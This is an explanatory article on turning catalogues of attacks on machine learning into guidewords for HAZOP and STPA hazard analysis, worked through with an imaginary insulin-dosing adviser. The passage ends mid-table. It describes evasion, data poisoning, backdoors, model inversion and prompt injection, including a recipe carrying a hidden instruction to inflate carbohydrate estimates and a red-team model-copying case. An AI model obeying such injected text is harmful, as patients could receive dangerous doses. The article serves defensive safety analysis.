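# Deriving HAZOP and STPA guidewords from catalogues of attacks on machine learning

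## What are HAZOP, STPA and catalogues of attacks on machine learning?

HAZOP and STPA are methods safety engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team goes through a design part by part with a set of prompt words, such as "no", "more" and "late", and considers what would happen if each part departed from its intended behaviour in that way. In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, analysts start with unacceptable losses, such as a death, and work back to the commands and circumstances that could cause them. Engineers developed both methods to prevent accidents, such as those caused by a stuck valve, a misleading gauge, or two programs that each work as intended but interfere with each other.

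Machine learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, can fail in those ways too, but attackers can also make them fail deliberately. Security researchers list known attacks in public catalogues, which they revise as new ones appear. Some safety researchers now propose using entries from these catalogues to prompt a HAZOP team or an STPA analyst. This may help engineers who know pumps and brakes notice threats they would otherwise miss, but it may also lead them to overlook threats that aren't in the catalogue.

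### The insulin adviser

This section illustrates both methods with an imaginary product, the insulin adviser, which helps a person with diabetes decide how much insulin to take. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends readings to a phone app. The app passes them to a dose model, a machine learning model that runs in the cloud and recommends a dose. The patient also types notes about meals ("two slices of toast, small orange juice"), and a language model turns each note into an estimate of carbohydrate for the dose model. The app shows the recommendation to the patient, who confirms or declines it. If the patient confirms, a pump delivers the insulin. Once a month the company retrains the dose model on data from all its users and puts the new version into service.

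The two losses that matter here are injury and disclosure of health data. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause a seizure or death, and too little leaves it dangerously high. Disclosure matters because the company holds a detailed record of what its users eat, when they eat it and how their bodies respond. The product is hypothetical, so it can illustrate how a method is applied but provides no evidence of how well the method works.

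### How a HAZOP session runs

HAZOP originated in the chemical industry about fifty years ago, and the international standard IEC 61882 defines its current form. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues) divides the procedure into four steps.

First the organisers set the scope and form a team of people who know different aspects of the system. For the insulin adviser, the team might include a sensor engineer, a developer of the dose model, a diabetes nurse and someone who runs the cloud service, with a leader to keep the session moving and a recorder to fill in the worksheet. Whether anyone on the team knows about attacks depends on whom the organisers invite.

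Next the team divides the system into nodes. A node is a part of the system, or a flow between parts, that the team examines on its own. The insulin adviser has nine:

1. Glucose readings, from the sensor to the phone app
2. Glucose history, from the app to the dose model
3. Meal notes, from the patient to the language model
4. Carbohydrate estimate, from the language model to the dose model
5. Recommended dose, from the dose model to the app
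6. Confirmation, from the patient through the app to the pump
7. Insulin, from the pump to the patient's body
8. Users' records, from the company's store to the monthly retraining
9. New dose model, from the retraining into service

The third step uses the attributes of each node, which are properties with an intended value. For the glucose readings, these are value, rate and timing. The team applies each guideword in turn to one attribute, then moves to the next attribute, skipping pairs that make no sense. Each remaining pair gives a deviation, meaning a departure from what the designers intended. For example, "more" applied to the value of the readings gives "the reading is higher than the true glucose level". IEC 61882 has eleven basic guidewords, listed here with a deviation of the insulin adviser for each.

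| Guideword | Meaning | A deviation in the insulin adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No (or not) | Nothing of what the designers intended happens | No reading reaches the app |
| More | Too much of a quantity | The recommended dose is too large |
| Less | Too little of a quantity | The carbohydrate estimate is too low |
| As well as | Something extra happens besides the intention | The app sends a second user's readings along with the patient's |
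| Part of | Only some of the intention happens | A meal note arrives without its last line |
| Reverse | The logical opposite happens | The app shows falling glucose as rising |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | The app shows a different patient's dose |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The pump delivers an hour before the meal |
| Late | Too late by the clock | Readings arrive twenty minutes old |
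| Before | Too soon in a sequence | The pump delivers before the patient confirms |
| After | Too late in a sequence | The app checks the dose limit once the pump has delivered |

In the last step, the team asks what could cause each deviation, what consequences it would have, and which existing safeguards protect against it. If the safeguards look weak, the team records an action for the designers. A finished row of the worksheet might look like this.

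| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Glucose readings, from the sensor to the phone app |
| Attribute and guideword | Value; more |
| Deviation | The reading is higher than the true glucose level |
| Causes | The sensor drifts with age; a medicine interferes with it |
| Consequences | The dose model recommends too much insulin; the patient's glucose falls too low |
| Safeguards | The patient must confirm each dose; the pump has a maximum dose |
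| Action | Ask for a finger-prick test before any dose above a set size |

Real rows follow the same pattern. Qi and colleagues analysed an underwater vehicle that docks itself, and one of their nodes is the flow of data from the vehicle's camera to its object-recognition software. The guideword "no" gives the deviation "no action". The hazard is an erratic trajectory, because a vehicle that does nothing drifts with the current. One cause is a temporary loss of sensor data, for which they list three safeguards, including a second guidance system that uses sound.

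The row for the glucose readings doesn't mention an attacker. Someone who falsified the readings on their way to the phone would produce the same deviation, and the team could list this under "causes", but the guideword doesn't prompt them to. It names only the deviation, so the team has to rely on experience to identify causes. If a catalogue of attacks can help a HAZOP team, suggesting malicious causes is an obvious place to start.

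The method also assumes, as Qi and colleagues state explicitly, that a problem can arise only where something deviates from the design intent. This assumption mostly holds for a chemical plant. It is less reliable for a model that can leak its training data while answering every query correctly, unless the team has included "reveals nothing about other users" in the design intent.

### How an STPA analysis runs

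Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the four-step method STPA from the idea that safety is a control problem. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes hazards as coming from both broken components and ordinary interactions between working ones.

The analysts first name the losses and then the hazards. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. "The patient has more insulin in the body than the food calls for" is a hazard that can lead to injury, and "people outside the patient's care can learn the patient's glucose history" is one that can lead to disclosure. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes how analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, which is a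 condition the system must meet. For example, the pump must never deliver more insulin than the patient needs.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the actions they issue and the feedback they receive. A controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Each one bases its actions on a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, which can be wrong. The insulin adviser has three controllers.

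| Controller | Control action | Feedback it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Dose model | Recommends a dose to the patient | Glucose readings; carbohydrate estimate |
| Patient | Confirms or declines the dose, which starts or withholds delivery by the pump | Readings and recommendation in the app; how the patient feels |
| Company's retraining team | Puts a new dose model into service | Users' records; accuracy tests |

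The controlled process is the patient's blood glucose, the pump is the actuator that carries out commands, and the glucose sensor provides feedback. The language model also belongs on the feedback side, because it works as a kind of sensor for meals, with free text as its raw signal, and issues no commands. The patient appears twice, as a controller who makes decisions and as the body that receives the insulin.

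Third, the analysts look for contexts in which each control action would be unsafe. Diemert and Weber give the phrases that guide this search: the controller provides the action, fails to provide it, provides it too early or too late, stops it too soon, or lets it run too long. These phrases resemble guidewords, but they apply only to control actions, whereas a HAZOP team applies guidewords to every flow in the design. One unsafe control action for the dose model is "recommends a full mealtime dose when the patient has not eaten", and one for the retraining team is "puts a dose model into service when outsiders could reconstruct users' records from its answers".

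In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which describe how an unsafe control action comes about or how a safe one goes wrong on its way to the pump. Suppose the patient types "skipped the pasta, just had salad" and the language model counts the pasta. The dose model receives a false carbohydrate estimate, its process model now includes pasta the patient never ate, and it recommends insulin for it. The false estimate is a causal factor, a condition that contributes to the scenario. Analysts look for such factors using a standard control-loop diagram marked with suggested causes, so STPA already contains a kind of checklist.

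William Young and Leveson extended the method to security as STPA-Sec. It keeps the four steps, but the losses can now include mainly security-related ones, such as disclosure, and in the fourth step the analysts also consider how somebody could cause the unsafe control action on purpose. The pasta example then gets a second scenario, in which the misleading words came from another person. STPA-Sec starts from losses and considers attackers late, while a catalogue starts from attackers and contains little about any particular system's losses. The analysis itself has to establish which parts of the control loop the listed attacks reach.

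Hong and colleagues describe STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and they note that developers outside fields such as aviation often have neither the time nor the training for it. A ready-made list of things to consider would appeal to these developers.

### Four classes of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, without changing the model itself. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, stress that the altered input looks normal. In the insulin adviser, a series of small changes to the glucose readings, each plausible by itself, could make the dose model output an excessive dose.

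Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the model misbehaves later. If the model misbehaves only in response to a trigger the attacker chose, the attack is a backdoor. The monthly retraining makes poisoning possible, since anyone who can register fake users can upload invented histories. Systems that learn from the public have been poisoned before. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay fed it coordinated abuse in 2016, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

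In model inversion, the attacker sends queries and studies the outputs to reconstruct private training data, without altering anything. A person with an ordinary account could submit thousands of made-up glucose histories to the dose model and work back from its recommendations towards the records of real patients. Attackers also use queries for extraction, which builds a copy of the model, and inference, which reveals whether the developers used particular data in training.

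Prompt injection is an attack on language models. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) divide a model's input into three parts: the developer's standing instructions, the user's message, and data such as documents, e-mails or web pages. The model should follow the first two and treat the third purely as content. An attacker injects text into the user's message (direct injection) or into the data (indirect injection), and the model mistakes it for an authoritative instruction. If a patient pastes a recipe from a website into a meal note, the recipe could contain a hidden instruction for the language model to report ten times the actual carbohydrate. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement among researchers that developers can contain but not eliminate prompt injection.

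They also separate it from a jailbreak, in which the attacker targets the model's safety training to obtain content that the model would normally refuse. The boundary between prompt injection and accident is less clear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines prompt injection as any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. On that definition, a patient has injected a prompt if they write "forget what I said about lunch" and their lunch is then left out of the dose calculation. A safety engineer would call this a foreseeable use of the product. The mechanism is the same, which is some reason to think that a list of attacks could also help identify accidents.

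### Three catalogues

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in which each entry is a class of attack. The latest final edition, AI 100-2 E2025, dates from March 2025. It treats predictive models, such as the dose model, separately from generative models, such as the language model. For both, it sorts attacks largely by whether the attacker wants to damage the availability of the system, the integrity of its outputs or the privacy of its data. For generative models, it adds misuse as a further aim.

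On 9 November 2026 NIST released a draft with the same title and a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. The shared title suggests a successor, but until NIST finishes it the 2025 edition is the one to cite. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, arranges the draft by type of machine learning method, by the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, meaning models that act through tools as well as answer questions, and adds an index of attacks on them. Its compilers drew on a review of the literature, conversations with specialists and NIST's own research. Comments close on 18 December 2026. (The draft speaks of "SI systems", for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now use for all AI.)

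MITRE ATLAS is closer to a record of what attackers do. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started it with Microsoft in 2020 and gave it its present name in 2021. MITRE bases the entries on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it. Outside companies supply much of the material. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen of them, including Microsoft and Siemens, for a phase of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

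A technique is the basic entry in ATLAS. MITRE groups techniques under tactics, each of which is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as gaining a first foothold or stealing data. CyberDefenders traces fourteen of the sixteen tactics to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The two new ones are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker comes to query a model or get a copy of it, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

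Case studies show how attackers use techniques in sequence. In one, Microsoft's red team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until the team could build a working copy. The team then found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused.

The entries vary greatly in how useful they would be to a safety engineer. The list of techniques from MITRE (2026) includes "Poison Training Data" and "Evade AI Model", which a HAZOP team could quickly place on a node. It also includes "Search Victim-Owned Websites", which an attacker does before touching the system and which doesn't correspond to any deviation in the design. The evidence for the entries also varies. MITRE has graded techniques by maturity since September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic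 setting. Higher grades require a demonstration on a realistic system or use by a real attacker.

ATLAS also changes quickly. The September 2025 release had 66 techniques and 33 case studies, while release 2026.05, dated 27 May 2026, has 101 techniques and 57 case studies. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* also listed 101 techniques in August, along with 77 sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so a safety record that cites "ATLAS" without a release number will soon be hard to check.

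The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications is much shorter, and its compilers mean people to use it as it stands. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write guidance for software developers. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026, with contributions from hundreds of specialists, and it offers explanations, attack scenarios and countermeasures. An entry is a category of risk in applications built on large language models. There is no grouping beyond rank, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives as follows:

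1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that these are the same ten categories as in 2025, though eight have changed position and one has been renamed. Several of them need no attacker, and to a safety engineer these look like hazards they already know by other names. Excessive agency means that an application has more power to act than its task requires, and misinformation can come from a model that nobody has tampered with.

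A high rank in OWASP's list shows that specialists are worried about a risk, but it does not measure how often the risk occurs. For the 2026 edition, OWASP compared its experts' judgement with thousands of recorded incidents. Prompt injection kept first place, although Infosecurity Magazine points out that relatively few recorded incidents involve it.

The three catalogues do not combine into a single list, and none of them is complete. Damianakis and Psounis find that NIST, MITRE and OWASP each subdivide prompt injection by a different criterion and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Of the 93 threats to machine learning systems that Foundjem and colleagues gathered, only 26 came from ATLAS. The rest came from a database of AI incidents and from research papers, and some had no counterpart in ATLAS at the time. A team that works through a whole catalogue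 therefore covers only what its compilers had recorded by the date of that edition.

### Three uses of an entry

A HAZOP team studying the insulin adviser's monthly retraining could use the catalogue entry "Poison Training Data" as a guideword. The team would add "poisoned" to "no", "more" and the other guidewords, and apply it to the users' records at node 8. The fit is awkward because "poisoned" describes what made the data wrong, while an ordinary guideword describes only how the data is wrong.

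An STPA analyst could use the same entry as a prompt for a loss scenario. The analyst starts with an unsafe control action, such as recommending too much insulin, and tries to describe how poisoned training data could lead to it. The entry supplies the cause, but the analyst has to work out who could upload false histories, how many it would take, and why the company's accuracy tests would miss the change.

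Alternatively, the team can use the entry at the end, as an item in a checklist of causes. It first finds deviations or unsafe control actions without any list and records the causes that come to mind, such as "the sensor drifts with age". It then reads through the catalogue to see whether to add others, such as poisoning.

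## Can the name of an attack serve as a guideword?

"Poisoned" doesn't fit the formal definition of a guideword well. Goromaru's *Issues and Problems of Guide-word for Security and Safety on Risk Management* quotes the definition in IEC 61882, which says that a guideword expresses and defines "a specific type of deviation from a property's design intent". A guideword works much like an arithmetic operator. "More" yields a deviation whatever the attribute, such as too much flow, too large a dose or too many readings a minute.

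One deviation usually has several possible causes. In *HazOpS Guidewords* (2019), a reference form for industrial HAZOP teams, the guideword "no" and the parameter "flow" give the deviation "no flow". The examples under it include a control valve that fails closed, a valve that closes because of an incorrect signal, and a pump that stops when the power fails. A team that starts with "no flow" has a reason to look for all of these causes and for others that aren't on the form, while a team that starts with "power failure" would find only one of them.

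### Operators, causes and consequences

Applying "poisoned" to the insulin adviser's user records gives "the records are poisoned", which doesn't specify what is wrong with them. An attacker might have added invented patients, changed the doses in real histories, or deleted every record of dangerously low glucose. A HAZOP team would treat these as separate deviations, using the guidewords "as well as", "other than" and "part of" respectively, while "poisoned" identifies only their common cause.

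"Evasion" has the same defect. An attacker who alters glucose readings to fool the dose model may make them too high or too low. The team needs to know which, because high readings lead to too much insulin and low readings to too little.

Prompt injection comes closer to being a deviation. The name refers to a method, but the method works by making a model confuse data with instructions, a fault that can also arise by accident.

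The name "model inversion" mainly refers to a consequence, the loss of confidentiality, which a HAZOP team would enter in the worksheet's "consequences" column. The name also refers to a method, but not to a deviation in any one flow, since every query might be well formed and every answer correct.

Saying an attack name such as "poisoned" aloud during a HAZOP session is reasonable, because guidewords are meant to stimulate the imagination and the word may get a team of pump engineers to think about training data. Using it to generate rows is harder to defend. A team that starts from "poisoned" is likely to look only for malicious causes and miss a faulty import that corrupts the same records. The team may also record the attack as a new row when an existing one already covers the deviation.

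### Earlier guidewords for security

Safety engineers were trying to write guidewords for attacks long before the current catalogues appeared. *Security Assessments of Safety Critical Systems Using HAZOPs* (Winther, Johnsen and Gran, 2001) keeps the HAZOP procedure and gives it new guidewords and attributes, so that a team can handle security within its ordinary hazard analysis. Goromaru describes their scheme as a phrase with four slots.

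| Slot | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pre-guideword | Deliberate; unintentional |
| Attribute | Disclosure; manipulation; stoppage |
| Component | Firewall; service |
| Post-guideword | Insider; technical failure; virus |

One filled-in phrase is "deliberate manipulation of firewall by insider". Winther and colleagues use "attribute" differently from IEC 61882. Their attributes are ways for a component to lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, so "manipulation of firewall" is already a deviation. The pre-guideword adds the intent and the post-guideword adds the source. For the insulin adviser, the scheme would give "deliberate manipulation of users' records by outsider" and "unintentional disclosure of users' records by technical failure". The same phrase structure covers attacks and accidents, and keeps the cause separate from the deviation. The examples in the table allow 2 × 3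 × 3 = 18 phrases for each component.

In *Writing Effective Security Abuse Cases*, Srivatanakul, Clark and Polack (2004) judged, without measuring it, that these guidewords were too restricted to draw out analysts' creativity. In their own method, they keep the standard guidewords, reinterpret them for security and apply them to use cases, which are short descriptions of how a person or another system interacts with the system under study. "More", applied to what a user does, can mean that an action is repeated many times or that many actions happen at once. "As well as", applied to the link between a user and a function, means that somebody else also has access to the function. They treat eavesdropping as a link that the designers never intended, such as a cable that gives off a readable signal. Analysts look for causes only after they have identified a deviation.

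*HAZOP-Based Security Analysis for Embedded Systems* (Wei, Matsubara and Takada, 2016) studies the software of an immobiliser, the device that stops a car from starting without its key. The work was first presented under the same title in 2015. According to Goromaru, Wei, Matsubara and Takada took their guidewords from a vocabulary of attacks on computers and networks, which Howard and Longstaff published in 1998 for describing security incidents. This is the closest precedent for turning catalogue entries into guidewords, but it involved no machine learning and the evidence for it is a single case study.

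Lists of attack words also need updating as attackers find new methods. Goromaru notes that analysts often use STRIDE as guidewords. STRIDE is a list of six threats that Microsoft researchers devised: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Okubo tried it on self-driving cars in 2018, found that it didn't cover attacks described at the Black Hat security conference, and added words for unauthorised operation, misuse and hijacking. Hayashi and colleagues added words for equipment faults, software bugs, human error and environmental conditions, which covered the accidents that the attack list had left out.

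### From an entry to a worksheet row

A catalogue entry can still contribute to a HAZOP if the team separates the deviation from the attack method. The procedure below combines the ideas above in a new way, and nobody has tried it with a real team.

1. Split the entry into the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the thing the attacker alters, the property the attack violates (confidentiality, integrity or availability) and the effect.
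2. Drop the method, meaning who the attacker is and how the attack works.
3. Ask whether an existing guideword, applied to some attribute of the relevant node, already yields what is left.
4. If none does, choose a new word. Keep it only if it makes sense at other nodes and can have an accidental cause.
5. Put the method in the "causes" column, with the name and release of the catalogue.

For the insulin adviser, the first step gives this.

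| Entry | Stage | Thing altered | Property | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Glucose readings | Integrity | The dose model recommends too much insulin |
| Poisoning | Training | Users' records | Integrity | The next dose model recommends wrong doses |
| Prompt injection | Use | Meal note | Integrity | The language model obeys the note |
| Model inversion | Use | Nothing | Confidentiality | An outsider reconstructs users' records |

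Neither evasion nor poisoning needs a new guideword. Without the attack method, evasion is the deviation that the team already found by applying "more" in its first worksheet row, and the catalogue entry adds one cause to it. "As well as" covers poisoning, since applying it to the content of the users' records gives false histories alongside real ones.

Prompt injection is a harder case. "As well as" gives "the note contains something besides a description of food". A team could get from there to a hidden instruction, but it could also stop at something harmless, such as a patient's remark about the weather. The danger comes from how the language model handles the text, and none of the standard guidewords clearly covers that. A possible addition is "taken as", for content of one kind that the system handles as another kind. It is general enough to pass the test in step 4, because the app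 could take a reading in one unit as a reading in another, and the retraining software could take test data as real patients' data.

For model inversion, applying "more" to the rate of queries gives "one account sends thousands of glucose histories". This is a real deviation, but the team would probably write "the server slows down" under consequences and move on. "Reveals" would be a more direct prompt for any flow that lets someone learn what the designers meant to keep private. It also covers accidental disclosures, such as a dose that appears on a locked phone where a colleague can see it.

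A strict analyst could fit both additions under "as well as" and keep the standard list unchanged. Step 3 requires judgement, so two teams might well answer it differently. The resulting rows, without their safeguards, look like this.

| Node | Attribute; guideword | Deviation | Accidental cause | Cause from the catalogue | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Glucose readings | Value; more | The reading is higher than the true level | The sensor drifts with age | Evasion: someone alters the readings by small, plausible amounts | Too much insulin |
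| 8. Users' records | Content; as well as | The store holds false histories beside real ones | Developers leave test accounts in the store | Poisoning: fake users upload invented histories | The retrained model recommends wrong doses |
| 3. Meal notes | Content; taken as | The language model takes part of the note as an instruction | The patient writes "forget what I said about lunch" | Prompt injection: a pasted recipe contains a hidden instruction | A false carbohydrate estimate, then a wrong dose |
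| 5. Recommended dose | Content; reveals | The answers let someone work out another user's records | An error message quotes another user's history | Model inversion: an account holder submits thousands of made-up histories | Disclosure of health data |

### Should guidewords be neutral about intent?

All four rows have a cause that needs no attacker, which is the main argument for neutral guidewords. A team that knows nothing about attacks can still find the deviation, and someone else can add the malicious causes later. *Adapting Hazard Analysis for Security Analysis*, a teaching session on HAZOP for security, similarly covers malicious and unintentional interference together.

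In *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis*, Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues (2026) studied a conventional control system for a spillway gate, which releases water before a reservoir can overflow its dam. They first applied standard guidewords to five parameters and found 18 deviations, all with accidental causes. They then asked how an attacker could cause the same deviations. For example, "less" had given a water-level reading below the actual level, which a dirty, drifting or damaged sensor could cause. The attacks they added include altering the signal on its way to the controller, tampering with the controller's software, and replaying old readings. They didn't need a new guideword to include these attacks.

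Intent did change the safeguards. An attacker could send the controller a false low reading and suppress the operator's alarms at the same time. Both deviations were already in the worksheet, but on separate rows, and the safeguards would work only if faults were independent. One safeguard was a pair of redundant level sensors, but a single attack could compromise both if they shared a network segment. Frempong-Kore and colleagues work through only these two deviations in detail, though they report the same pattern across all 18.

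The insulin adviser has a similar weakness. The action in its first worksheet row was to require a finger-prick test before any dose above a set size. This is a sensible check against a drifting sensor, because the drift doesn't depend on the threshold. But an attacker who knows the threshold can keep every false dose just below it. With neutral guidewords, the team therefore needs to ask at each row whether the person who caused the deviation could also get round the safeguard. With Winther and colleagues' pre-guideword, the team considers intent at the start instead, but then has to consider every deviation twice.

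Separating attacks from accidents can obscure what they share. An older list, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), contains eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. It doesn't match them one to one, but some are closely related. A "perturbation attack", its term for much of what later catalogues call evasion, resembles two of the unintentional failures: natural inputs that a model gets wrong though nobody has altered them, and common corruptions such as noise or a tilted image. All three can end in the same wrong output. A reader could easily miss the connection, because the document describes the attack as a breach of integrity and the other two as threats to the "safety of the system". Qi and colleagues' machine learning guideword "perturbed" covers both attacks and accidents, since either an attacker or noise can perturb an input.

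Siva Kumar and colleagues also asked whether each attack breaks the usual rules of access. They judged that seven of the eleven, including perturbation, poisoning and model inversion, do not. In these attacks, the attacker sends queries or data as an ordinary user would. An analyst using a guideword such as "unauthorised" would miss them, but might find them with a guideword that describes the system's behaviour.

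A neutral guideword can hide differences in severity, however. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Malicious samples at a poisoning rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Random errors in 8% of the data would probably do far less damage, because an attacker can choose the samples that shift the model most. A team that relies on its experience of clerical errors will underestimate the risk of "false histories beside real ones".

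The company's accuracy tests are a useful safeguard against a bad import but a poor one against a backdoor, because a backdoored model can pass unless the test data happens to contain the trigger. If the team drops the method from the guideword and forgets to put it in the "causes" column, it loses this distinction.

### How much one name can cover

"Prompt injection" is one entry in OWASP's list. Damianakis and Psounis divide it into six classes, 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques in PIAtlas, their taxonomy of October 2026. They classify only how an attacker constructs the text. To make the same request, the attacker may manipulate the instruction itself, make the text look as if it came from a trusted source, disguise the wording, offer a reason to comply, invent a situation that makes compliance seem appropriate, or dictate the form of the answer.

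This makes PIAtlas a good source of causes but a poor source of guidewords. Suppose an attacker wants the language model to report ten times the actual carbohydrate. Any of the 131 sub-techniques could carry that request, and each success would produce the same deviation at node 3. If every sub-technique were a guideword, the team would write the same row 131 times. Any of them could also carry a request to report no carbohydrate, which leads to the opposite injury. The technique doesn't determine the consequence, so the team still has to work that out from the design.

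Other lists would give a team guidewords of different kinds. Damianakis and Psounis reviewed 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found that 709 of them described something other than how the attacker builds the text, such as the attacker's goal or the route by which the text arrives. Words from several such lists would overlap, and some would be causes and others consequences.

The variety matters most when the team records its safeguards. In researchers' benchmark collections of attacks, 5% of the templates disguised the wording, compared with 69% of a sample from a contest where attackers faced working defences. If the team lists "prompt injection" as a single cause and "input filter" as the safeguard, it can't tell whether the filter can read disguised text. If it entered a few of the six classes as separate causes, it would have to check.

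### The cost of a longer list

The team must apply each new guideword to every attribute of every node, so the work grows quickly. The insulin adviser has eight nodes that carry information, not counting the one that carries insulin. Suppose, for illustration, that each has three attributes (content, rate and timing), and that the team uses seven standard guidewords and spends three minutes on each deviation.

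| Guidewords | Deviations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven standard words | 8 × 3 × 7 = 168 | 8.4 hours |
| Seven standard words and two general additions | 8 × 3 × 9 = 216 | 10.8 hours |
| Seven standard words and ten attack names | 8 × 3 × 17 = 408 | 20.4 hours |

The team needs 2.4 hours to review the deviations from two general words, and 12 hours for those from ten attack names. If it used all 101 techniques in ATLAS as guidewords, it would have 2,592 deviations to review, which would take about 130 hours of meetings.

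These totals are upper limits, because a team skips pairs that make no sense. Frempong-Kore and colleagues kept 18 deviations for their five parameters, out of the 35 that seven guidewords would allow. Attack names would produce more senseless pairs than general words do. For example, it is hard to see what "inverted" would mean for the timing of a glucose reading. The team would dismiss many of these pairs in seconds, but it would still have to read each one, and people dismiss pairs too quickly when they are tired.

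*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion and adds that the results become questionable if there are too many or too few guidewords. Goromaru points to the limits of short-term memory, which holds about seven items by one estimate and about four by another. Seven general words are near the limit, and seventeen are well beyond it. Goromaru also describes how people on a team that tries too hard to be complete spend their time filling every box, or write one thing in each box and stop thinking.

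If a team treats the ten attack names as causes, it avoids most of this work, because it checks them only against the rows it has kept, and most names are relevant to only a few nodes. Poisoning, for example, could affect the users' records and the new dose model, but it has no obvious relevance to the pump.

### Reasons to keep the names

General words have a weakness too, because they are abstract. Goromaru observes that people who are new to a guideword may look at it and think of nothing. A diabetes nurse who is asked to apply "as well as" to a store of medical records is unlikely to think of fake patients, but might if asked "Could someone poison this?"

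However, people can recognise an attack from its name only if they know the name. When Siva Kumar and colleagues tried out their list, software developers and lawyers often matched the machine learning failures to familiar attacks, such as data theft. Someone who hears "model inversion" and thinks of a stolen database will propose encryption, which does not stop a model from leaking information through its answers. Each name therefore needs a sentence of explanation and preferably an example from the system being analysed.

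Names also go out of date. The 2019 list does not include prompt injection. Its nearest entry is "reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a model do a different task. A team that took its guidewords from that list would have had to add one later, whereas the guideword "taken as" needs no revision when attackers find a new way to hide an instruction.

The name belongs in the record for the same reason. If a cause is recorded as "Poison Training Data, ATLAS release 2026.05", a reviewer can see where the idea came from and which release to compare with the current one. ATLAS also gives its case studies identifiers, so an engineer who doubts that prompt injection happens outside laboratories can look up AML.CS0035, an attack that extracted data through Slack's AI assistant. A reader can't trace the phrase "The note is taken as an instruction" to a source in this way.

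Safety engineers already use specific words in this way. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance on SWIFT, a structured what-if technique, includes a checklist of words such as vandalism, arson, fog and flood to help a team think of the causes of hazardous events. The Ministry advises the leader to keep the checklist and use it to prompt the experts, rather than hand it to them. Srivatanakul and colleagues prefer general guidewords for finding deviations, but they warn analysts not to neglect the checklists in which security specialists have accumulated their experience.

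## How have HAZOP studies of machine learning systems brought in attacks?

Two research teams included attacks at different points in their HAZOP studies of vehicles. Qi and colleagues wrote attacks into the guidewords of HILLS, their hierarchical version of HAZOP for systems that contain machine learning. TIGARS, a British and Japanese project on autonomous road vehicles, kept standard guidewords and added malicious acts to the list of possible causes. The two studies are unusually easy to compare because both vehicles used a version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a neural network that finds and labels objects in camera images.

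### Attacks as guidewords: HILLS

In the underwater vehicle that Qi and colleagues studied, YOLO locates the dock in prepared camera images, and the vehicle then plans a path to it. They considered such a system too complex for a single HAZOP, so they divided the analysis into three levels. The system level covers the vehicle in operation. The machine learning lifecycle level mainly covers collecting data, training the model and deploying it, and the inner level covers the layers of the network. The eleven nodes are spread across these three levels.

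| Level | Nodes |
|---|---|
| System | User; hardware components; data transmission |
| Machine learning lifecycle | Data collection; labelling; data preprocessing; hyperparameter setting; model deployment; localisation |
| Inner | Feature extraction; object detection |

(Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how fast the network learns.) In a network of up to five layers, each layer becomes a node. In larger networks, the team groups layers into blocks by function.

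Qi and colleagues call a fault at the two lower levels a latent hazard because it involves no hardware and so can't hurt anyone directly. Wrong labels, for example, make the network less accurate, and the vehicle may later fail to recognise an obstacle.

They gave three standard guidewords new meanings for the lifecycle level and added five words for the two lower levels.

| Guideword | Status | Meaning in HILLS |
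|---|---|---|
| Part of | Redefined | A definition or setting is incomplete |
| Less | Redefined | There is less data |
| More | Redefined | There is a large amount of data |
| Wrong | New | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | New | A data value or flow is invalid and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | New | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | New | External attackers have perturbed the data |
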